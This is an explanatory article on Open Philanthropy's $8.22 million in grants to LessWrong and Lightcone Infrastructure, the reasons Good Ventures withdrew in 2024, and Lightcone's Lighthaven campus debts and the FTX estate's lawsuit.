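# Open Philanthropy's funding of LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, and how it ended

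## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and how much did it give?

Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy, which investigates charitable projects and recommends grants to them, recommended $8.22 million for LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs it. LessWrong is a web forum for essays and discussion about reasoning, decision-making and, most often, artificial intelligence. Oliver Habryka and his team have run it since 2017. The team is now Lightcone, based in Berkeley, California, which also runs the AI Alignment Forum, for research on making AI systems safe, and Lighthaven, a conference and residential campus in a former hotel. Open Philanthropy's support narrowed in 2023 and ended in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for the grants, stopped funding several areas.

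### The forum and the team behind it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. The rationalist community, a social and intellectual network, grew up around the site and its interest in better reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Habryka describes the site's decline in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, his fundraising page on Manifund, a platform where donors back charitable projects. He writes that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped maintaining the forum around 2012, and that by 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. He blames old software and a lack of moderators.

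In 2017 he began rewriting the software from scratch. The rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, opened late that year with a full-time team. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong*, its launch coincided with the release of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which Yudkowsky also posted chapter by chapter. The AI Alignment Forum followed in 2018 as a subset of LessWrong. Since 2019, LessWrong's code has also run the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.

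For years the team worked under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an adult-education nonprofit that runs workshops on avoiding cognitive biases and making better decisions. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it took in donations and handled the legal side for the team, which had no charitable status of its own. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and moved beyond websites. It opened the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and helped start a machine learning course for would-be safety researchers. Habryka later moved the work from CFAR to a separate nonprofit.

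### The grants

A member of staff at Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, investigated each project, and the organisation then recommended an amount. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid the grant. Approval by Open Philanthropy's staff was therefore never enough by itself to secure funding.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each have a short entry for every grant on their websites. Open Philanthropy named Claire Zabel as the investigator of the first grant to LessWrong, and LessWrong's staff reviewed the text before publication. Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* dates that grant to April 2020, and its *LessWrong — General Support (2021)* dates the second to May 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* dates the third to September 2022, in describing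 the earlier support that the 2023 grant followed. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* dates the last grant to October 2023.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | LessWrong | $300,000 | None stated | General support for LessWrong.com and the team's other rationalist and EA websites and projects |
| May 2021 | LessWrong | $460,000 | None stated | The same |
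| September 2022 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $4,500,000 (two grants) | Two years | General support for work such as the Lightcone Offices and LessWrong |
| October 2023 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,960,000 (two grants) | Two years | $2,590,000 for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects; $370,000 as an exit grant for Lightcone's other work |
| **Total** | | **$8,220,000** | | |

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy was a minor backer of the LessWrong website, with two grants totaling $760,000, about 9% of everything it would recommend. The September 2022 award was almost six times as large as both together and makes up more than half of the total. Spread over its term, it comes to $2.25 million a year. That is close to Lightcone's entire average annual spending between 2020 and early 2023, which Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, put at around $2.3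 million, excluding the building works at Lighthaven.

The 2023 award works out to $1.48 million a year, about a third less. These yearly figures are only a guide to the size of each award, because the stated two-year terms overlap and neither funder has published a payment schedule.

As of July 2022, LessWrong and Lightcone had received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $2 million from the FTX Future Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum entry. Open Philanthropy had thus given roughly 15% of the three funders' total. Two months later, it awarded another $4.5 million, slightly more than the roughly $4.3 million the other two had given together. SFF is a grant programme financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a rotating group of recommenders proposes its grants. The Future Fund was the grant programme of the crypto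 exchange FTX, and it ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

The purposes of the grants also changed. The 2020 and 2021 grants were for websites. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, which describes the 2022 grant, lists the offices before the forum. By October 2023, the description no longer mentioned the offices. Seven-eighths of the money went to LessWrong and unspecified new projects, and the remaining eighth was an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder stops supporting it. None of the four descriptions names Lighthaven, which Lightcone had bought and renovated by October 2023.

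### When the funding began

The funders' records of grants under LessWrong's own name begin in 2020, although some accounts date the relationship to about 2018. Open Philanthropy usually mentioned earlier support when it renewed a grant. For instance, it linked the $460,000 grant of 2021 to the April 2020 award. The description of the April 2020 award mentions no earlier support. The EA Forum entry's figure of $760,000 also equals the sum of the 2020 and 2021 grants, which leaves nothing for earlier years.

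If earlier Open Philanthropy money reached LessWrong, it most likely came through CFAR, where Habryka's team worked. In January 2018, a few months after the relaunch, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1 million over two years for general support. The grant had no fixed use, so CFAR could have spent part of it on the forum. But Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* does not mention LessWrong. It describes an interest in workshops that might steer talented people towards high-impact careers, especially in work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant mainly by evidence of such career changes.

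Open Philanthropy could also fund a single project within CFAR. In 2018 it recommended a separate $560,000 grant for SPARC, a summer programme on rationality that CFAR housed. If it had meant to fund LessWrong that year, a similar earmarked grant would have been the obvious way to do it, and none is on record. By 2020 CFAR and LessWrong were plainly funded separately. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* lists $375,000 for CFAR in February, two months before LessWrong's first grant.

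Open Philanthropy may still have subsidized LessWrong indirectly through CFAR. CFAR also had an earlier two-year grant of $1,035,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, and its term would have covered the months when Habryka was rebuilding the site. No public record shows whether any of that money paid for programmers or servers; only CFAR's internal accounts could. The documented funding of LessWrong starts in April 2020, and a start in 2018 is possible but unproven. Even if CFAR had passed on every dollar of the January 2018 grant, the total would rise only from $8.22 million to $9.22 million.

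### Why the grantmakers valued the site

In 2020 Open Philanthropy described LessWrong as a site that "seeks to improve reasoning and decision-making". Its larger grants were part of a programme to build the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control. The site was valuable to the programme because of what its readers went on to do.

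Asya, a grantmaker on the team, explains the reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* by comparing a person who does useful work directly with one who spends the same short time persuading an equally able friend to make a career of it. The persuader can nearly double their lifetime impact. The argument also requires that outsiders can reliably change what other people do with their careers, and Open Philanthropy ran two surveys that bear on this.

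In 2020 Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey, mostly of people whom its staff or their advisers knew and expected to do unusually valuable work for the long-term future. About 200 replied. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do, using open questions and a list of 34 organisations, authors and groups. It converted the answers into "impact points", giving more weight to respondents whose work it thought more important. For some organisations it then divided cost by points, so a lower figure is better.

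LessWrong 2.0 cost about $46 per point. The summer programme SPARC cost $9, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism together with the EA Forum $223, and CFAR $273. A dollar given to LessWrong therefore bought almost twice as many points as one given to 80,000 Hours and about six times as many as one given to CFAR.

Habryka made these figures public in a fundraising appeal. Rose's report omits them because Open Philanthropy did not want to rank the items publicly. Habryka notes that Open Philanthropy chose the organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and that Lightcone removed one that had ranked below LessWrong, at that organisation's request. He also notes that SPARC's $9 excludes the value of its largely volunteer labour.

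LessWrong did well largely because it cost little. By total influence, Rose placed the site in a "second tier" with CFAR and OpenAI, below 80,000 Hours, the local and university EA groups and Yudkowsky's own writing, though on some metrics it matched those above it. Rose thought that most of the influence in the data dated from 2015 to 2018. LessWrong 2.0 opened only at the end of 2017, so the survey missed most of the new site's life, and some respondents who credited "LessWrong" may have meant the old site.

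Rose raised a more basic objection, that the data consist mainly of success stories. The survey invited people who were already doing, or heading for, the work that Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage. It would have missed anyone whom a forum or workshop had driven away entirely, so it was poorly suited to finding harm. This matters more for LessWrong than for most of the list, because respondents reported bad feelings and bad effects more often for items with rationalist ties, even where the net influence was fairly high.

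About 350 people took the second survey, in 2023. As before, Open Philanthropy invited the respondents, and one aim was to evaluate its own past grants. Two sets of counts of respondents' top four influences are public. Habryka published counts, which Open Philanthropy had rounded to the nearest five, of the influences people picked after going through a long list. Asya published what 329 respondents wrote when asked to name theirs without a list.

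| Influence | Mentions with a list (Habryka) | Mentions without a list (Asya) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 66 |
| University groups | 90 | 82 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 70 | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 37 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky's writing | 40 | 12 |
| Lightcone in all, with LessWrong | 55 | 15 |

When shown a list, people credited Lightcone roughly as often as the conferences. Without the list, Lightcone's count fell by almost three-quarters, while the count for university groups hardly changed. People may overlook a website they have read for years until someone mentions it, or the list itself may have inflated Lightcone's count. Yudkowsky was also counted as a separate influence, although many of his readers discovered his essays on LessWrong.

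The ranking by mentions per dollar depends on whether prompted or unprompted mentions are counted. Habryka divided the prompted mentions by each organisation's approximate budget from 2020 to early 2023 and got 6.8 per million dollars for Lightcone, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, about 5 for university groups and 3.6 for the conferences. He called the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and thought the case for Lightcone as the very best option was unstable. Dividing the unprompted mentions by the same budgets supports his doubt, giving about 2 per million dollars for both Lightcone and the conferences, 3.4 for 80,000 Hours and 5 for university groups.

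Both surveys measure averages, but a grantmaker has to decide whether additional money is worth giving. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so a second million dollars might add far less than the first. The surveys are also much stronger evidence for the website than for the rest of Lightcone. The 2020 figures cover only LessWrong 2.0, while the 2022 award that multiplied Open Philanthropy's support also paid for offices. In 2023, Lightcone's work outside LessWrong drew about 15 mentions when respondents were shown a list and only about three when they weren't. The exit grant in October went to this other work.

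## Why did the funding stop?

Open Philanthropy's support for Lightcone ended in two steps. In 2023 its grantmakers declined to keep paying for most of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, and Open Philanthropy could no longer renew the LessWrong grant.

Much of the public information about the reasons comes from one long argument between Habryka and Moskovitz in the comments under the June 2024 announcement on the EA Forum. Moskovitz has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. Replies that quote him or address him by name still identify his main comments.

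### The 2023 cut

According to Habryka in that thread, the first step was Open Philanthropy's decision to fund nothing but LessWrong. Lightcone had last applied for funding about 14 months before he wrote, around April 2023. He wrote that he generally had little contact with his grantmakers, and that after six months of delays they told him the decision "out of the blue", while he was still expecting to tell them more about Lightcone's plans. They had never asked how much money he wanted or what the work would cost, so he guessed that they had either never considered his other projects or dismissed them early on.

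His dates match the grant records, since six months from April 2023 is October, when Good Ventures made its last award. His description of the terms is slightly too strong, because the October money also covered exploratory new projects and the exit grant.

Habryka was especially disappointed about Lightspeed Grants, a programme he hoped would let donors other than Jaan Tallinn give to important causes. He had asked Open Philanthropy to cover software development and running costs, not to supply money for regranting, and he got almost nothing. He sensed that its staff thought the programme was a waste of time and money. He also wrote that they had discouraged him from this kind of work for years, mostly in casual conversation, and that he largely stopped working on Lightspeed because of the cut.

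Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that helped Tallinn give money away. Habryka replied that this was "not a crazy decision" on Open Philanthropy's part, though it had hurt the programme. The first cut may therefore have an ordinary explanation: the grantmakers liked the forum, doubted the other projects and thought someone else should pay for them. However, this explanation relies on Habryka's account of the conversation alone. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing about its AI grants in general, warned that most guesses about its refusals are wrong.

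### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wrote that it had expanded quickly and had underestimated how much time and energy its leaders would need for each new cause. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It apologised to the grantees, whom it had already told, and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It expected to give up significant opportunities to do good and hoped that other donors would take on some of them.

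Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, confirmed in the comments that Good Ventures had made the choice itself and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Habryka pressed him on how much this would limit the staff, predicting that many of them would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. He also called the change a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a judgement call.

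Good Ventures did not name any of the sub-causes. In his post about the announcement, Berger gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one example of a new area that Good Ventures would not fund. Readers who asked for the full list had to assemble one from hearsay, covering wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, later reported losing support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Moskovitz wrote in the thread that "the attitude in EA communities is 'give an inch, fight a mile'", and that he would not discuss specific decisions because people would use the details to attack him.

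The announcement never mentioned rationalist community building. The label comes from Habryka, who wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in "almost any amount" of it. Two other people support the substance of his claim. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures had decided to leave the "broad space" in which Lightcone worked. After criticising the rationality community in his replies to Habryka, Moskovitz wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", and added that this held even if supporting it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

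### Habryka's explanation

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might carry "unacceptable reputational costs for Dustin Moskovitz". He wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the exclusion applied no matter how strong the case was for the rest of an organisation's work. He found the exact boundaries confusing and thought the funders were still settling them, but Lightcone seemed "solidly out". As far as he knew, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety and existential risk still thought LessWrong was well worth funding and Lightcone's other projects were at least promising.

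Good Ventures had presented the cuts as a way to concentrate on fewer areas. In the EA Forum thread, Habryka mainly argued that the pattern of the cuts didn't fit this explanation, because AI safety remained a priority and Lightcone worked on AI safety but was still ineligible. He concluded that Good Ventures was "blacklisting" particular methods, associations and conclusions among people who shared its aims, not simply reducing its list of causes. He asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy judge it.

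He also thought the policy would backfire. He argued that work outsiders found strange had helped attract other large donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and that dropping it would deprive the field of money and talented people. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Neither offered evidence that could settle the point.

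In April 2025 Habryka made his case at length to Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton on their podcast. According to their summary, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), his main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

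The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided" and that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about it. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

If Moskovitz's concern began in mid-2023, while Open Philanthropy was considering Lightcone's request, it might explain the first cut and why the October grant was so narrow. A concern that began in early 2024 would have come too late to affect that grant. The range of dates Habryka gives includes both possibilities.

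### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz thought that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He said his giving also used up "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". His work in national politics, for example, made him anxious about retaliation, though he believed in it enough to accept that anxiety. But after thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he was still not convinced that the money would do more good there than for chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but such areas kept multiplying, and each one took some of his attention. When he cut back, he looked for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential".

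Moskovitz criticized the rationality community more sharply. Rationalists value what they call decoupling, which means judging a claim on its merits regardless of its author's other beliefs or how it looks to outsiders. He thought that in practice this had become "a kind of purity test" that let in people with fringe opinions as long as they held one view that was both unpopular and true. He did not want to find out that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

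A commenter thought this might refer to Manifest, a forecasting festival at Lighthaven that had recently drawn criticism over some guests' racial views. The commenter argued that Manifest was barely more of a rationalist event than an EA one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in spaces that were not their own. Habryka rejected this description, writing that rationalists did not dismiss someone on every subject because of one taboo opinion, but were very selective about whom they came to respect.

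These comments also explain why LessWrong lost funding even though the staff thought well of it. Moskovitz wrote that he had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not tell from his impressions when a grant was made whether he would later regret it. He could not get to know everyone in the community himself, and he wrote of Open Philanthropy, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." So he cut in "broad strokes", accepting that he would lose some valuable work. Habryka thanked him for being clearer about this than the announcement had been.

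Moskovitz and Habryka largely agree about what happened but disagree about the motive. Good Ventures excluded a whole category of work, including Lightcone's, without weighing each group in it.

Moskovitz also wanted more large donors to share the work. He felt this was finally happening when FTX began giving on a large scale, and after FTX collapsed he became "quite fixated" on the problem again. He told Habryka that they wanted the same thing and that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged projects like Lightspeed Grants. In the short run, though, his decision left groups like Lightcone with fewer funders.

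### How much does reputation explain?

Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that could damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might cause them more problems. Moskovitz at first called this "basically right" and added that the problems affected the whole EA movement too. He later withdrew the comment, saying he had agreed with the second half, about problems in general, and that readers kept reducing everything to PR. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Habryka replied that he had not meant only PR either.

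The same dispute came up again a year later in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One listener objected that "reputation" oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons and made him look worse than his own words did. The listener thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money supported, and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Another commenter replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but had confirmed "the broad strokes".

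Moskovitz's own examples show that reputation was at least part of the reason. A commenter in the 2024 thread suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent organisation, which could then fund unusual work without implicating him. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive because the public would still blame him. He gave the example of a 2019 grant that he and Tuna had made to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still held the grant against him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

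The best objection to the reputational explanation came from a commenter who argued that almost all the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned either the FTX scandal or work that Good Ventures would go on funding, especially on AI risk. The one possible exception the commenter could think of was Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had paid for as a conference venue. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, but replied, "I come from the 'less is less' school of PR", meaning that he could still reduce the number of things that attracted criticism.

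The objection works against the idea that Good Ventures simply dropped whatever embarrassed it, since AI safety would then have been among the first areas to go. It is weaker against the trade-off Moskovitz described. He believed strongly in AI safety and would put up with bad press for it, but smaller problems were enough to make him withdraw from areas he believed in less.

Reputation probably also mattered more in some areas than in others. Moskovitz said he lacked conviction about funding work on insects, and nobody in the thread could point to a press scandal about shrimp. His stated objection to funding the rationality community was that his money might help to promote certain people in it. Habryka's explanation is therefore strongest for Lightcone itself. Even there, Moskovitz expressed both dislike of what he had funded and worry about what others would think of it, which are separate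 motives.

Leaving might not distance him much, either. Another commenter pointed out that news articles still described Lighthaven as an EA venue, whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it.

### Would Open Philanthropy have renewed the grant?

Habryka presents Lightcone as a group that its funders rated highly but could no longer support financially. Rose's late 2024 comment supports only part of this account. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for AI safety and would probably remain so for some years. Rose also thought it reasonable for donors who shared Lightcone's goals to count it among their best options.

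Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or how much to give. "I'm not sure where we would have landed there", Rose wrote. One reason for doubt was that extra money has diminishing returns for a site written mostly by its users. Rose suspected that returns fell more steeply there than at many other grantees, perhaps three to ten times more steeply, but called this "a very made-up number". On the other hand, better design could still improve discussions, and Lightcone's staff were already taking large pay cuts.

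Rose had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. The grantmakers had already refused in 2023 to keep funding most of them, so any renewal would most likely have been for LessWrong again. With the 2024 exit, Lightcone lost a good chance of more money for the forum, but it is much less clear that Lighthaven or the grantmaking projects lost any funding.

In principle, Open Philanthropy could still have recommended Lightcone to another donor. Berger wrote in the thread that it was open to working in the areas Good Ventures had left if a new funder wanted to join it. Habryka doubted that such a donor should give through Open Philanthropy. He expected its staff to keep considering Moskovitz's reputation whoever was paying, and thought a large new donor would do better to hire some of them away into a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped instead that Open Philanthropy would gain several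 large donors and depend less on him, and he offered to give up his seat on its board.

### Changes since 2025

Good Ventures has reversed some of its exclusions. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of work on AI policy from the political right of centre, and "a couple other smaller areas", such as research on the long-term future, case by case. He did not think this was a very large change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could take good projects to them.

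Good Ventures' return to digital minds shows that it could change its position even on work that Moskovitz had considered a liability. In 2024, he had used the subject as an example of work that could hurt the movement, because it might make people associate AI safety with conscious machines out of *The Terminator*. Berger did not mention rationality community building, although his list of smaller areas was not exhaustive.

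Two months later, in his December 2025 fundraising appeal, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, "appears to continue to have some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. He did not say how he knew, and "appears" suggests that he was inferring it. He still believed that its staff considered Lightcone highly cost-effective. He expected no change during 2026, though he planned to apply to any institution that would consider him.

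There is no sign of a renewed grant in 2026. In the middle of that year Habryka discussed AI safety funding with Austin Chen of Manifund, and by then his criticism went well beyond Lightcone's case. He said that Open Philanthropy had first won Moskovitz's trust through the openness of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, whose readers could follow and check its reasoning. He thought Coefficient Giving had largely given up this openness, and that its grantmakers no longer published their thinking as they once had.

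He was planning a rival system that would let donors see exactly which projects their money would support before committing it. He mentioned Moskovitz as someone who might use it.

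## What did the campus and the FTX collapse cost Lightcone?

When Good Ventures withdrew in June 2024, Lightcone already owed about $1 million a year in interest on Lighthaven. A month earlier, FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued to recover money that FTX had given away. In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next year, including $2 million on mortgage payments. In the comments on *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that missing those payments would mean "something close to bankruptcy". He estimated that he could cut spending by at most 20%, even if he let go of all the specialist programmers and a third of the core staff.

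### The hotel and the loan

Lightcone completed its $16.5 million purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, on 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. Habryka maintains that FTX never gave Lightcone money for the campus, Lighthaven. But he writes that FTX encouraged him to "expand aggressively", and that he therefore never planned for the campus to break even.

The money came from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore holding company that belongs to Jaan Tallinn. A LessWrong question, *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, pointed to the company's name in county property records, next to an "assignment of rents", which lets a lender collect a property's income if the borrower defaults. Slimrock also held a deed of trust, so it could force a sale if the payments stopped. According to the FTX estate's later court complaint, the loan was $20 million, enough for the purchase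 and $3.5 million of building work. Habryka has called it a mortgage from Tallinn.

A June 2026 LessWrong post described the loan as interest-only at 5%, which matches the $1 million a year in Lightcone's accounts. One critic argued that the payments were instalments on an interest-free loan, which Lightcone would clear in 20 years. This is unlikely, because Habryka always calls the payments interest and the post still put the debt at $20 million, although Lightcone had made two payments in 2025.

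In his 2024 appeal, Habryka put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million. His later figure of $7–8 million included $1.2 million for a neighbouring building, which Lightcone owns outright. Water damage and mould made the work more expensive than he had expected. The loan covered $3.5 million, and he wrote that the remaining $3 million or so came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. Some of Open Philanthropy's general support therefore went into Lighthaven, although none of its grant descriptions mentions the campus.

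How much the project has cost depends on what the property would sell for. Habryka valued it at $20 million, the size of the loan from Slimrock, but thought that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million. At $20 million, he calculated that Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off by late 2024. He added the $3 million of donated building money to $1.5 million of operating losses, then subtracted the $2 million that the old Lightcone Offices would have cost over the same period. At $15 million, the loss would be $7.5 million, and a sale would leave Lightcone $5 million short of repaying the loan, so it could not count on selling the campus to raise money for LessWrong.

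### Who owns Lighthaven?

Sources disagree about who owns the hotel, partly because the nonprofit at the top of the ownership chain has changed. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC bought the hotel. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) names CFAR as the LLC's owner, and CFAR, then Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, reported the property and the debt in its tax filings for 2022 to 2024. A separate nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. already existed, but Habryka wrote in 2024 that it had done nothing except receive $50 into its bank account.

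By June 2026, after the team had left CFAR, the LessWrong post on the loan listed Lighthaven LLC, a subsidiary of Lightcone Infrastructure, as the owner of the campus. The property presumably passed from CFAR to Lightcone along with the rest of the work.

One of Habryka's statements seems to contradict this. When someone asked whether the FTX lawsuit put the campus at risk, he replied that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity in Lighthaven" and that the details were "a bit messy". He probably meant that the loan was as large as the property's value, not that Tallinn was literally the owner. A lender with a deed of trust gets paid before ordinary creditors, so the FTX estate would have gained little by forcing a sale.

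### The campus accounts

Lightcone rents out the campus to cover its costs. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, its announcement on the EA Forum, quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone thought were good for the world. Lightcone asked organisations it already knew what the most they would pay was, then charged them the midpoint between that amount and the extra cost to Lightcone. As money ran short, Habryka moved to more ordinary bargaining.

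| Year | Running costs | Interest | Revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, forecast | $0.8 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| 2024, result | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 2025, forecast in late 2024 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $2.6 million | None |
| 2025, result | $2.6 million | $1.0 million | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |

In 2024 and 2025 the campus earned much more than Habryka had forecast, but it also cost much more to run. The two errors cancelled out exactly in 2024. In 2025 revenue was $600,000 above the forecast and running costs were $1 million above it, leaving a gap of about $400,000. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) puts the campus's share of that year's donations slightly higher, at around $500,000. Both figures are smaller than the $600,000 shortfall that Habryka had forecast for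 2025 at the end of 2023.

Property tax accounts for about $300,000 of the 2025 costs. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, a process that takes two to three years. If the application succeeds, Lightcone would get back the tax it paid in the meantime, and the 2025 gap would shrink to roughly $100,000. The June 2026 post gave a smaller shortfall than Habryka's accounts did, about $150,000. If the post left out the tax, that would explain most of the difference.

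These accounts also leave out some of the core staff's time. One donor worried that Lighthaven would drag LessWrong down. Habryka, describing a normal year, answered that the danger was instead that LessWrong would drag Lighthaven down, because the campus nearly covered its own costs while the website earned almost nothing. Another commenter looked at the year donors were about to fund, added 35% of core salaries, about $490,000, to the $1 million of overdue interest, and concluded that just under half of the money Lightcone was raising would go to Lighthaven.

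Lighthaven also lost its largest customer. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million for five months in 2025 and then decided to move its next summer programme to its own building. Habryka thought the campus would eventually earn more without MATS, since most other events pay more per day, but he expected revenue to rise by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. By June of that year, bookings for the autumn were sparse.

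### The deferred interest payment

Lightcone could not afford the annual interest payment due in early November 2024, and Slimrock agreed to wait until March 2025. The next payment was due in November 2025, so donors had to cover two payments within a year. Lightcone therefore needed $3 million for that year and expected to need only about $2 million in later years.

Habryka's December 2025 appeal gives inconsistent dates for the deferred interest payment. Its main text agrees that Lightcone paid the 2024 interest in 2025, but a footnote says the payment was deferred from 2023 to 2024. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the 2024 appeal described the arrangement while it was in force, and a payment deferred only until 2024 would not have doubled the bill for 2025.

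The fundraiser raised only a little over $2 million, so for a while Lightcone did not have enough for both payments. Habryka planned to borrow against the neighbouring building, worth about $1 million, if needed, but commercial lenders offered poor rates to a nonprofit. New grants in mid-2025 made the loan unnecessary. Including the late payment, the campus used about $1.4 million of donations in 2025, out of the $3.1 million Lightcone spent beyond its income.

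### The FTX estate's claim

The FTX estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation as defendants, and "fraudulent transfer" as the main ground. American law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover money the company gave away shortly before it failed, if the company meant to cheat its creditors or was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. "Fraudulent" refers to the giver's conduct, so an innocent recipient may have to repay money it has already spent.

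According to Protos, the estate wanted $4.9 million that FTX had sent in 2022, made up of a $2 million grant in March and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million. Protos describes a $1 million deposit on the hotel as additional, but it is almost certainly part of the $4.9 million. The complaint dates ten transfers to 3 October, which together made up a $1.5 million grant. It also gives four dates between July and September, two of them for the halves of the deposit, which already makes 14 transfers with the deposit included. Without the deposit, FTX's grants come to $3.9 million, close to the $4 million that Habryka says Lightcone received.

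The estate alleged that Lightcone had bought the hotel partly with FTX's money. It had records of the two deposit payments to a title company, which holds money while a property sale goes through. But it alleged only on "information and belief" that much of the October grant had also gone into the campus. Plaintiffs use that legal phrase for something they suspect but have yet to prove.

Habryka replied that the grants had mostly paid for the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. He wrote that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and that the title company should have returned it to FTX when the sale closed, but FTX collapsed that week and nobody there answered. The FTX estate called the deposit a loan, to be repaid once the mortgage was in place. On this evidence, Tallinn's loan paid for the hotel, and FTX's money helped to secure the deal until the loan arrived. The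 grants probably still helped the campus indirectly, because Lightcone was paying for offices, a website and a building site in the same months, and a grant for one of them freed money for the others.

The complaint also accused CFAR of ignoring the estate's letters for months in 2023. Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered. Nearly all the bankruptcy lawyers he had interviewed over several months told him to wait, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle and anything he wrote might be used against him. By 2024 he thought this advice had been "kind of a mistake".

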